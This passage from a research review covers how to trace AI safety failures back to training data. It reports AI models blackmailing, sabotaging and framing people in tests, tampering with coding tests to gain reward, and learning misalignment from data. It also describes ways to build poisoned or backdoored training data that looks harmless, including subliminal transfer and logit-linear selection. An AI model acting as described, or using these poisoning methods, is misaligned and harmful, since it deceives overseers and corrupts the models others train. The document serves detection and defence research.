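Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking robots by removing subsets of rollouts and retraining. The method's linear datamodeling scores were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference and reduced the computation needed. However, the test covered only two consecutive rounds. The theoretical argument for ignoring the sampling effect also assumes a learning rate that falls quickly, and Liu and colleagues say the effect could be larger in other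 settings.

Learned cheating seems a likely exception. If a model occasionally passes a coding test by tampering with it, and the reward rule gives this full marks, training reinforces the tampering. The next round of rollouts then contains more examples of it, which reinforce it further.

Liu and colleagues also applied their method to a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, that was learning to write less toxic text. They scored the rollouts over several rounds, removed those that most hindered training, and retrained. On average, this reduced toxicity to a given level more than three times as fast as ordinary training, and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' filter. The method therefore finds rollouts that slow progress towards a reward, but a safety investigator may suspect that the reward itself is wrong.

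In the cheating example, suppose 1% of 1,000 attempts in a round tamper with the test. Deleting one of these ten rollouts leaves nine, and the next round brings more. Even accurate scores would assign little to each rollout, for the same reason that they fail with redundant fine-tuning data. Correcting the reward rule would stop training from reinforcing any of them. The more useful comparison is therefore

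Δ(R) = φ(model trained with reward R) − φ(model trained with corrected reward R′).

Hu and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. In their simple games, the most harmful records tended to be ones where the algorithm had misjudged the value of a move, for example by treating a step away from the goal as a good one. If the algorithm had judged it correctly, the same move could have been a useful example of what to avoid.

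Developers can test a suspect environment (a set of tasks with its scoring rule) by training with and without it. Anthropic describes this as part of its usual process for investigating bad behaviour. This form of attribution is crude, but it measures the actual effect of removing the environment, and it is more practical than testing individual rollouts because there are far fewer environments. Reading the scoring rules alone may not identify the source, because some researchers have reported misalignment after reinforcement learning with rewards that seemed harmless.

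### How much reinforcement learning adds in Gemini

Before tracing rollouts, a developer would want to know whether reinforcement learning contributes to the failure. It seemed to add very little in Google DeepMind's comparison of SFT-only and production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

Some tests posed ethical dilemmas and recorded whether the model chose the wrong action and whether it identified the scenario as a test. Others measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. In a coding task, the model had to speed up a program, and a judge model checked whether it had cheated the timing script. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and used judge models to check the answers and reasoning for various behaviours.

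The close match between the versions surprised the team. The coding result is the most informative because reinforcement learning often rewards passing a test, which makes it an obvious possible cause when a model cheats.

The result is harder to interpret for rare behaviour. The team warns that many of the positive findings on user prompts are probably false. If the judges wrongly flagged 2% of answers, two models that truly misbehave 0.2% and 0.4% of the time would have measured rates of about 2.2% and 2.4%, which would hide the fact that one misbehaves twice as often as the other.

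The comparison also doesn't fully rule out reinforcement learning as a historical cause. If an earlier model that had gone through reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT responses, the new model could have picked up its habits from them. The comparison also can't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed, since both versions went through both stages. Google DeepMind attributes Gemini's safety properties to the combination of the two, and makes no such claim about other developers' models.

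### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

In May 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the original source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Futurism, in *Blame Game*, accused the company of shifting the blame to the internet at large. Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more complicated than either the statement or the criticism.

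Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour in a blackmail test. Its safety training might have encouraged blackmail by mistake, or training for other skills might have generalised badly. The third explanation, which they think is largely correct, is that its safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test gives the model tools and a job to do.

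The evidence comes from changing the training or the test, and the argument doesn't depend on any attribution method. One experiment changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the Claude character.

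They also trained a base model on synthetic documents before turning it into a chat assistant. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AIs that behaved well, though the stories did not focus on blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% without changing the later fine-tuning data. What the model learns to expect of AI characters therefore affects whether it blackmails.

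This still doesn't show where the original expectations came from. The good stories could have suppressed a tendency with different origins, just as honest answers about China suppressed censorship they hadn't caused in Conmy's experiment. A direct test would be to remove stories about evil AIs from the pretraining data and train a new model. Kutasov and colleagues don't report doing this, and say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

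Their argument against the other two explanations also has a gap. They trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning and found that its alignment kept improving, which suggested that this stage wasn't causing the problem. But they used only environments that target harmlessness. The result is decent evidence that those environments weren't encouraging blackmail, but it can't show whether training for coding or other skills contributed.

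The same research also provides strong evidence that post-training matters. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the average only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the average fell to about 3%.

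A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked even better, reducing the rate to about 1%. The rate was 19% without the last step in making the dataset, in which a Claude model rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. As in the Gemini swaps, the choice of responses made a large difference.

Anthropic's evidence is therefore compatible with Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind changed Gemini's fine-tuning responses but kept its pretraining the same, while Anthropic's document experiment changed what the model learned before fine-tuning and kept the fine-tuning data the same. Both changes affected blackmail. In its public statement, Anthropic mentioned pretraining's role but left out the gap in its own safety training.

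### Does pretraining text create the disposition?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closer to the missing test. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding more documents about aligned AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened but did not eliminate these effects.

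This is the best evidence that text about AI can cause misaligned behaviour, because the researchers changed the pretraining data. It makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of Claude's blackmail came from stories already on the internet, since the effect of adding many synthetic documents may differ from that of removing natural ones.

Pretraining seems to shape broader character traits too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions corresponding to such traits form in a model's activations early in pretraining, and that later training refines these directions without erasing them. An assistant's personality may therefore be mostly a particular mixture of traits the base model already had. But knowing when a trait appeared doesn't identify the text that produced it, and the paper leaves that question for future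 work.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the training text behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and used sparse autoencoders to see which internal features became stronger. They then amplified individual features in models without the harmful training. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a feature that responds to attempts to make a chatbot "evil" or "uncensored" led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% when the same model was fine-tuned on bad advice.

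The researchers next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features. The documents were a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, because the studied models' own data is private. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and control, and political opinion pieces. Documents on a wide range of subjects activated the features for sarcasm and mockery, and for some of these features no topic made up more than a tenth of the top documents. A trait that a model learned from a tone used across many subjects would be very hard to remove by filtering topics.

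These rankings show which documents the model represents as villainous or mocking, but a model can represent a document that way even if training on it had no effect. To test whether the text could cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the top documents, lightly edited into answers to questions. This mostly made the models incoherent. Gemma 3's highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of its answers were incoherent.

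Vetter and colleagues had more success when another model used each document as inspiration for a new question and answer. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. With pairs based on random documents, the misalignment rate was only 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributed to the misalignment, but only after a model had turned it into something an assistant might say. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that the synthetic answers indicate which persona to attach.

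The failure with human-written text doesn't rule those documents out as a cause, because training a finished assistant on 1,000 web pages is very different from leaving such pages out of pretraining, when the model was first learning to represent villains. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational and say they lacked the resources for the direct test.

Another result suggests that the two stages interact. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that the composition of the pretraining data affects how misaligned a model becomes after harmful fine-tuning. It also reports that misalignment spreads more easily when the test prompts are structured like the fine-tuning prompts. If the pretraining finding holds, the same harmful examples can have different effects on different base models, and their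 attribution scores won't necessarily carry over from one model to another.

### What would it mean to name one source?

Suppose a developer could train four versions of a model, with and without stories about evil AIs in pretraining, and with and without tool use in its safety training. The blackmail rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pretraining text | Safety training on chats only | Safety training on chats and tool use |
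|---|---|---|
| Includes evil AI stories | 40% | 2% |
| Excludes them | 5% | 1% |

The top-left model blackmails 40% of the time. Removing the stories lowers that rate by 35 percentage points, and extending the safety training instead lowers it by 38. The two effects add up to 73 points, which is more than the original rate. Both stages are causes, and asking which one produced most of the behaviour makes sense only if one specifies what happens in the other stage.

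The developer can measure how much depends on the combination:

40 − 5 − 2 + 1 = 34 points.

So 34 of the 39 points between the worst and best models require both the stories and the gap in safety training, which means that fixing either stage alone removes nearly all of the problem. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, would divide the credit by averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders, giving pretraining 18 points and post-training 21. A developer could wrongly conclude from this split that fixing one stage would remove only about half of the problem.

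The interaction also affects what attribution can find. With the broader safety training, removing every evil AI story lowers blackmail by just one point, so accurate scores for those stories would be close to zero. With chat-only training, the same stories account for 35 points. An investigator tracing the disposition should therefore examine a version of the model in which later training hasn't suppressed it. A lightly fine-tuned model, like those in Kutasov and colleagues' document experiment, seems better than a base model, which may not be able to act as an assistant.

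Researchers disagree about which stage developers should try to change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* argues for early pretraining, because that is when the traits form. Google DeepMind plans to intervene in SFT, where it can test a change without repeating pretraining. A fix made in SFT may not generalise. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like its blackmail test, the model almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. A fix doesn't have to start in pretraining, though, because the advice about ethical dilemmas was ordinary fine-tuning data and it generalised well.

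A developer can get much of the benefit of the four-model comparison without pretraining twice. Kutasov and colleagues changed the model's expectations by training an existing base model on extra documents. A developer could make two versions of that step and follow each with two different SFT datasets, which would produce four models fairly cheaply. If blackmail changes only with the SFT data, scoring the pretraining corpus would probably waste money. If it depends on both the extra documents and the SFT data, a two-stage influence score could help find the pretraining text responsible, though nobody has yet shown that this works for a safety failure in a large model.

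## Can attribution detect harmful data that looks harmless?

In most of the experiments so far, someone who knew what to look for could recognise the harmful data. For example, a judge model picked out bad financial advice, and a probe found refusals. But some training data changes a model's behaviour even though neither a human reader nor a judge model can detect anything wrong with it. Researchers call this covert influence. Attribution could in principle flag such data, because it scores the data's effect on the model rather than its text. Several groups tried versions of this idea in 2026. In small experiments, their methods could often identify the hidden trait, but finding the individual examples responsible for it is harder.

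### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known kind of covert influence in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only plain lists in the right format and used them to fine-tune a student model, which began as a copy of the teacher but never saw the owl prompt. After fine-tuning, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, according to Hughes (2026) in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. The results were similar for other animals and for trees.

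Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and they kept only correct answers whose reasoning showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. *Nature* published the research in April 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) presents it as a reason for more thorough safety checks.

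The filters probably didn't miss a readable hint about owls in the number lists. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, gave them examples to learn from, and read many of the examples themselves, but none of this reliably revealed the trait. Better evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. A readable hint should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint.

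*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to more complicated behaviour, including a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a test where the model acts as an agent. It also reports that the effect is sensitive to the exact setup. These results show that such transfer is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens by accident.

### Why unrelated outputs move a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also prove that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher.

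A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. Let f be the model's output on some input x, and J the derivative of that output with respect to the weights. For a small δ, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, a step with learning rate η changes its weights by

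ηJᵀJδ.

To see whether this movement is in the teacher's direction, take its dot product with δ:

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. This is true whether x is about owls or numbers, as long as the step is small and the two models share their starting weights.

The guarantee still allows a single example to move the student only slightly towards the trait. Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's trait consists of raising the second one by 1, so δ = (0, 1). On one training example, J = (1, 0.1). The student then moves by η(0.1, 0.01), which is a little towards the trait and ten times as far in an irrelevant direction. A second example with J = (−1, 0.1) moves it by η(−0.1, 0.01). The two irrelevant movements cancel, and the two small movements towards the trait add up. After thousands of examples like these,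 the trait could be the main thing the student has learned in this toy model, with its cause spread so widely that no example stands out.

Moving towards the teacher also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the teacher's trait. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show that the student does acquire it in an idealised case. If the teacher acquired a behaviour φ in a single step along its gradient, then δ = c∇φ for some positive c, and the student's step changes φ by about ηc‖J∇φ‖², which again can't be negative. They tested this kind of transfer on networks that read handwritten digits and also produce a second, meaningless set of outputs. The teacher trained only on digits, and the student trained only to copy the teacher's meaningless outputs on random noise. The student still learned to recognise digits much better than chance, provided it had the same starting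 weights as the teacher.

The theorem doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and they argue that fine-tuning transfers this vector to the student.

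However, Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that this match depended on how the teacher was biased in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they used a steering vector, the change in the student's activations closely matched it. Students of prompted teachers acquired comparable preferences without such a match, and an attempt to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers failed. A single vector may therefore explain the effect only for some models and prompts.

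Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between an animal and its numbers is meaningful. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. The researchers added random noise to the model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful association, but the student's change in preference became 1.9 times larger in Gemma and 1.3 times larger in Llama. This suggests that the link depends on arbitrary quirks that teacher and student share. If so, reading the numbers more carefully won't help, and investigators need the model to interpret them.

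### Transfer between model families

Subliminal learning would be a fairly contained problem if it only happened between copies of the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two other kinds of covert influence that don't have this limit.

In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference, say for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers. The experimenters remove any answer that mentions the UK. A judge model, told which preference to look for, then removes answers with even subtle signs of it. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers.

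The filters may have missed some ordinary associations, which would make this result less alarming. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up research found that phantom-transfer data often contains subtle traces of the preference, which judge models and people can identify by reading it. Their own results also fit that explanation, which would account for the transfer between families, since unrelated models would all learn from a readable hint. A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forerunner of the phantom-transfer work, preferred the term "subtle generalization" and considered the effect more predictable than real subliminal learning.

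The two effects can be hard to separate, because true subliminal learning sometimes produces weak transfer between families too. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) mentions that separately trained models may converge on similar internal representations, which could explain this. Still, readable traces seem the better explanation for strong transfer. A judge can miss these traces because it reads one answer at a time. A slight lean towards British examples, for instance, may be invisible in one answer but obvious when someone compares thousands of answers from a biased teacher and an unbiased one.

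The other method, logit-linear selection, requires no new text at all. The experimenter starts with an existing set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They write a system prompt s that describes a trait, such as extreme sycophancy, and use a model π to score each pair:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)].

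The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response with the sycophancy prompt, and the second measures this without the prompt. If the values are 0.5 and 0.2, the pair scores 0.3. Both responses might be about pasta and contain nothing sycophantic, but a sycophantic model would favour the preferred one slightly more than an ordinary model does. The experimenter keeps only the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student model on them.

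Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a small Olmo model to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in a public preference dataset, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. They then trained five models from several families on each selection. Every model showed more of the intended trait than it did after training on randomly chosen pairs. So a real preference dataset can contain a subset, about 3% of the pairs in this case, that teaches sycophancy without looking sycophantic. In the full dataset, pairs with the opposite effect may cancel it out.

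In 2024, He and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on selected harmless examples, many of them lists or maths questions, could make it much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They selected the examples by comparing their gradients and activations with those of openly harmful ones. This was an early sign that gradients and activations can reveal risks that aren't apparent from an example's text.

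### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments fine-tune a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. One group of researchers found that the owl effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. If they are right, it poses little risk to developers who fine-tune whole models.

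Feng and colleagues dispute this. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher and tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter rank. A student with a rank-1 adapter, the most restricted kind, named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. They think low rank matters because it is a form of regularization, which limits how freely training can change a model.

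To test this, Feng and colleagues tried other forms of regularization. With 10,000 examples, rank-256 students barely acquired the preference, but when the researchers penalised large changes to the weights, these students acquired it about as strongly as rank-8 students, or more so. More data had a similar effect, provided the examples were new rather than repeated, although full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. One possible reason is that a restricted student can't learn the detailed patterns in the numbers, so it learns a simpler change that explains them, which is to behave like a model that loves cats.

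The penalty experiment is good evidence that the effect isn't unique to low-rank adapters. But full fine-tuning transferred almost nothing at this scale, which supports the more reassuring part of the original claim. Feng and colleagues also reported each setup at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, which is reasonable for testing whether transfer is possible but overstates how strong accidental transfer would usually be. Frontier developers have far more data, which should increase the risk, but they rarely train on so much data from one biased teacher alone.

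Some tests also miss transfer that has occurred. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. A developer who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the data was safe.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

A filter looks for the trait in the text. But if a prompt shaped the teacher's output, the data should be more probable under that prompt than under any other, even if no reader can tell why. Hu, Koyejo and Potts turn this into a detection method called SALVE. It searches for the system prompt s that best explains the dataset's responses y to its queries x, which means minimising

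L(s) = −E[log p(y | x, s)],

where p comes from the original model with its weights frozen. Let s\* be the teacher's real prompt. The loss then splits into two parts:

L(s) = constant + E[KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s))].

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible s is the teacher's own prompt. The argument assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but it explains why lists of numbers can contain enough information to recover a sentence about cats.

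It isn't feasible to try every possible prompt, so SALVE works in three steps:

1. It trains a "soft prompt", a block of 128 vectors that takes the place of the system prompt and doesn't have to correspond to real words.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, and the model often puts the soft prompt into plain English.
3. It builds the final prompt one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds it tests 64 candidates on 256 training examples and keeps the four that make the data most probable.

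Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One of the cat prompts described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Given the recovered prompts, the original model named the target animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the teachers' actual prompts and about 5% for Qwen's default prompt. An earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words named the right animal in 7 of 20 runs. The other methods, including one in which a separate language model read examples from the data and proposed prompts, never did.

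The trait was often recoverable even when the student didn't learn it. Llama 3 students showed little change after ordinary subliminal training, but SALVE still found the animal in their data. The students did acquire the preference when the researchers either added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training or updated only the vectors that represent input tokens. A developer who trains one model on a dataset and sees nothing wrong therefore can't assume the data is safe for a different training setup.

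SALVE is less reliable in more realistic conditions. When the researchers diluted the biased lists with unbiased ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same point that the student's behaviour began to change. It was therefore about as sensitive as training a student and asking it the right question, but using SALVE doesn't require knowing the question. It did much worse when a steering vector had biased the teacher. In about a third of those runs, it found a prompt that named the animal but rejected it because another prompt fitted the data better. A short piece of text may be unable to describe everything that a change to a model's internals does. This is a concern because real teachers mostly acquire bad traits through training, not through a sentence in their prompt.

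On the preference pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment, SALVE found a prompt that revealed the trait in at least one of three runs for almost every student model. To test whether a prompt was revealing, the researchers had a language model read it and predict how the student's behaviour had changed. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost never pointed to the traits. The results were uneven, though. One sycophancy prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a digression into strong opinions about carbs, and another was just a request for a playful tone. An investigator who didn't already know the trait would have to test the candidate prompts on a trained model to find out which was right.

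### Looking for what a teacher's datasets have in common

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the trait in the students' weights. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from one suspect teacher. The investigator fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. Each change should include a task-specific skill and a trait that is much the same across datasets.

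Averaging the changes isn't enough, because the skill is usually much larger than the trait. STIFLE therefore also measures how much the changes vary between datasets and favours the directions that vary least. If Δ̄ is the average change and S the covariance matrix that describes the variation, the estimated trait direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄.

Suppose training on three datasets moves the model 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 units along the trait direction, and 2, 8 and 5 units along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6, and the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

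The investigator still has to find out what this direction means. To do this, Egan and colleagues steer the model strongly along it and read the output. When they tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions. They report that the method recovered the animal preferences without labels, and that removing the direction suppressed the preferences with almost no effect on the model's task performance.

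The method depends on two assumptions, which fit a trait like loving owls better than they fit many safety failures. One is that every dataset transmits the trait about equally. Egan and colleagues argue that it matters little if this is false, because a trait that transfers erratically won't reliably appear in the student. Gemini's blackmail looks like a counterexample. It depended heavily on which model had answered the roleplay prompts, so a coding dataset and a roleplay dataset from the same teacher might transmit it to very different degrees. However, that teacher and student began with different weights, so STIFLE's theory doesn't apply directly to them.

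The other assumption is that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. A tendency to cheat on coding tests probably violates this, because a dataset that teaches a model to pass more tests may also teach it to cheat more. Egan and colleagues consider it unlikely that the traits known to spread through subliminal learning would help with the tasks. Those traits now include the tendency to hack in *Beyond Owls*.

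STIFLE also returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a harmful trait. A teacher's polite tone might be just as consistent across its datasets as a hidden bias. Egan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method a screening procedure.

### Gradients, activations and clean comparison sets

Gradients offer a more direct way to examine a dataset before training on it. If the teacher produced its numbers with a steering vector v added to its activations, adding a little of v to the original model should make those numbers more probable. The average gradient over the dataset should therefore point partly along v. Hadley and Gultepe collected 30,000 number lists for each animal and found that the average gradient correlated with v, but the original model's activations on the same data did not. This supports the idea that the signal lies in how the data would change the model rather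 than in how the model represents the data.

However, they report the correlation only for steered teachers. Their test also compares the gradient with a vector the experimenters already had. An investigator could make a similar vector for each suspected trait and check it, but would miss any trait they didn't suspect.

Activations may still be useful. *From Data to Behavior*, by Wang and colleagues (2026), sets out the general problem of predicting a dataset's unintended effects before training on it. Egan and colleagues describe its approach as probing for hidden signals in a model's average internal representation of the dataset. Hadley and Gultepe's negative result does not rule out such signals, because they checked activations only for a match with a particular vector.

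Activations are more clearly informative after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference often reveals the subject, even on unrelated text, and the method also worked for subliminal learning. But mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. Frontier models are already fine-tuned on a broad mixture of data, so the method may do much worse on them than on a model trained only on numbers.

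A clean comparison dataset helps with the mixture problem. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed GradDiff, an unsupervised method for identifying a poisoned trait. They tested it on phantom-transfer datasets from poisoned teachers and a clean teacher. They want to explain cases like the blackmail and censorship in Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, and they argue that researchers have underrated controlled substitutes for such messy problems.

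The arithmetic shows why a clean set is so valuable. The average gradient on the poisoned answers includes the pull towards the trait, but also everything else the answers teach, such as their length and tone. If a clean teacher answered the same prompts, its average gradient includes nearly all of those other lessons. Subtracting one from the other leaves

ḡ(poisoned) − ḡ(clean) ≈ the contribution of the trait.

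An investigator with both datasets can also run the kind of swap that linked blackmail to roleplay in Gemini.

Developers will rarely have such a pair. Gemini's answers differ from Olmo's in many ways besides blackmail, and a difference between their gradients would include all of them. An earlier version of the same teacher would be a closer match, if the developer has kept one and knows that it lacks the trait.

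### From the trait to the examples

Most of these methods identify a trait or a suspect dataset, as the table shows, and not individual examples.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What the method identifies |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE | The dataset and, for number lists, the teacher's base model | A readable prompt that describes the dataset's effect |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher and the shared base model | A direction in the weights, which still needs interpreting |
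| Average gradient (Hadley and Gultepe) | The dataset, the base model and a steering vector for a suspected trait | Whether the dataset matches that trait |
| GradDiff | In its testbed, a poisoned dataset and a clean one | The poisoned trait |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | The model before and after fine-tuning | The subject of the fine-tuning |
| Logit-linear score | Preference pairs and a prompt that describes a suspected trait | Individual preference pairs |

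When a single biased teacher wrote the whole dataset, the developer may not need to identify individual examples. If every list of numbers carries a little of the trait, the developer can discard the dataset and have a different teacher write a new one. Scores for individual examples matter more when the biased data is scattered through a larger collection and nobody has recorded which model wrote each example.

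Experimenters have used the logit-linear score to build harmful datasets, but developers could use the same formula to filter out harmful data. A developer worried about sycophancy could write a prompt describing it, score every preference pair and remove the highest-scoring ones. The trained model may still become sycophantic if the remaining pairs also lean slightly towards sycophancy.

If the developer doesn't know which trait to suspect, SALVE could supply the prompt. Its results suggest that this might work even for lists of numbers. The average loss on the biased lists was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the right prompt makes each token about 11% more probable. That difference is too small for anyone to notice, but it would make a list of 40 tokens about 70 times more probable. With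 the prompts SALVE recovered, the factor would be about 24. Real lists will vary, but an investigator with a good guess at the trait and access to the right model could separate many biased lists from unbiased ones by comparing each list's probability with and without the prompt.

A further complication is that some harmful data does almost nothing until a developer adds clean data to it. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, each with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time when it saw this prompt, roughly the same as before training. The researchers then diluted the cheating examples with clean ones that had an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned.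 The clean data created a backdoor, because the misalignment rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt but didn't change under an ordinary one.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of a trait is

a × task + b × trigger,

where each variable is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. In the poisoned data, the coding task and the triggering prompt always occur together, so training only establishes that a + b = 1. If the model attributes the trait to the task, a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, and the trigger does nothing when the user asks about something else. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which forces a to be 0. Now b must be 1, and the trigger brings out the trait on any subject.

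This makes it harder to say which data is responsible. Deleting either the poisoned or the clean examples would prevent the backdoor, so an accurate attribution method would give both groups positive scores, and a developer who trusted the scores might delete harmless data. Testing each dataset separately could miss the backdoor. A developer could correctly find that the poisoned examples alone have almost no effect, then create the backdoor by mixing them with the rest of the training data.

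## Where has attribution found a real fault and led to a fix?

In most experiments so far, the researchers had planted the fault or already suspected where it came from. Xiao and Aranguri compared a probe, a judge and a gradient method on a more realistic case, OLMo 2, whose fault arose by accident. Preference training had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests. Deleting or reversing the highest-ranked preference pairs made this much rarer but didn't eliminate it. OpenAI has also traced an odd habit in its commercial models to their training, though its account doesn't mention attribution scores.

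### A loophole in OLMo 2's refusals

OLMo 2 7B refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after preference training. If the user adds "no more than 50 words" to the request, the model still refuses before preference training but sometimes complies after it. Other harmless instructions, such as a request for formal English, have a similar effect.

Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts of this kind from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled 100 responses to each, and used a judge model to identify the harmful ones. After preference training on the original data, 7.6% of the responses were harmful, compared with almost none before. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version. Standard safety tests miss the problem because their harmful requests lack the word limits that real users often add.

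OLMo 2's developers had generated the preference data automatically. For each prompt, they sampled responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the preferred one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. If the rubric included following instructions, a harmful answer that kept to a word limit could have outscored a refusal.

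### From activations to a ranking of the data

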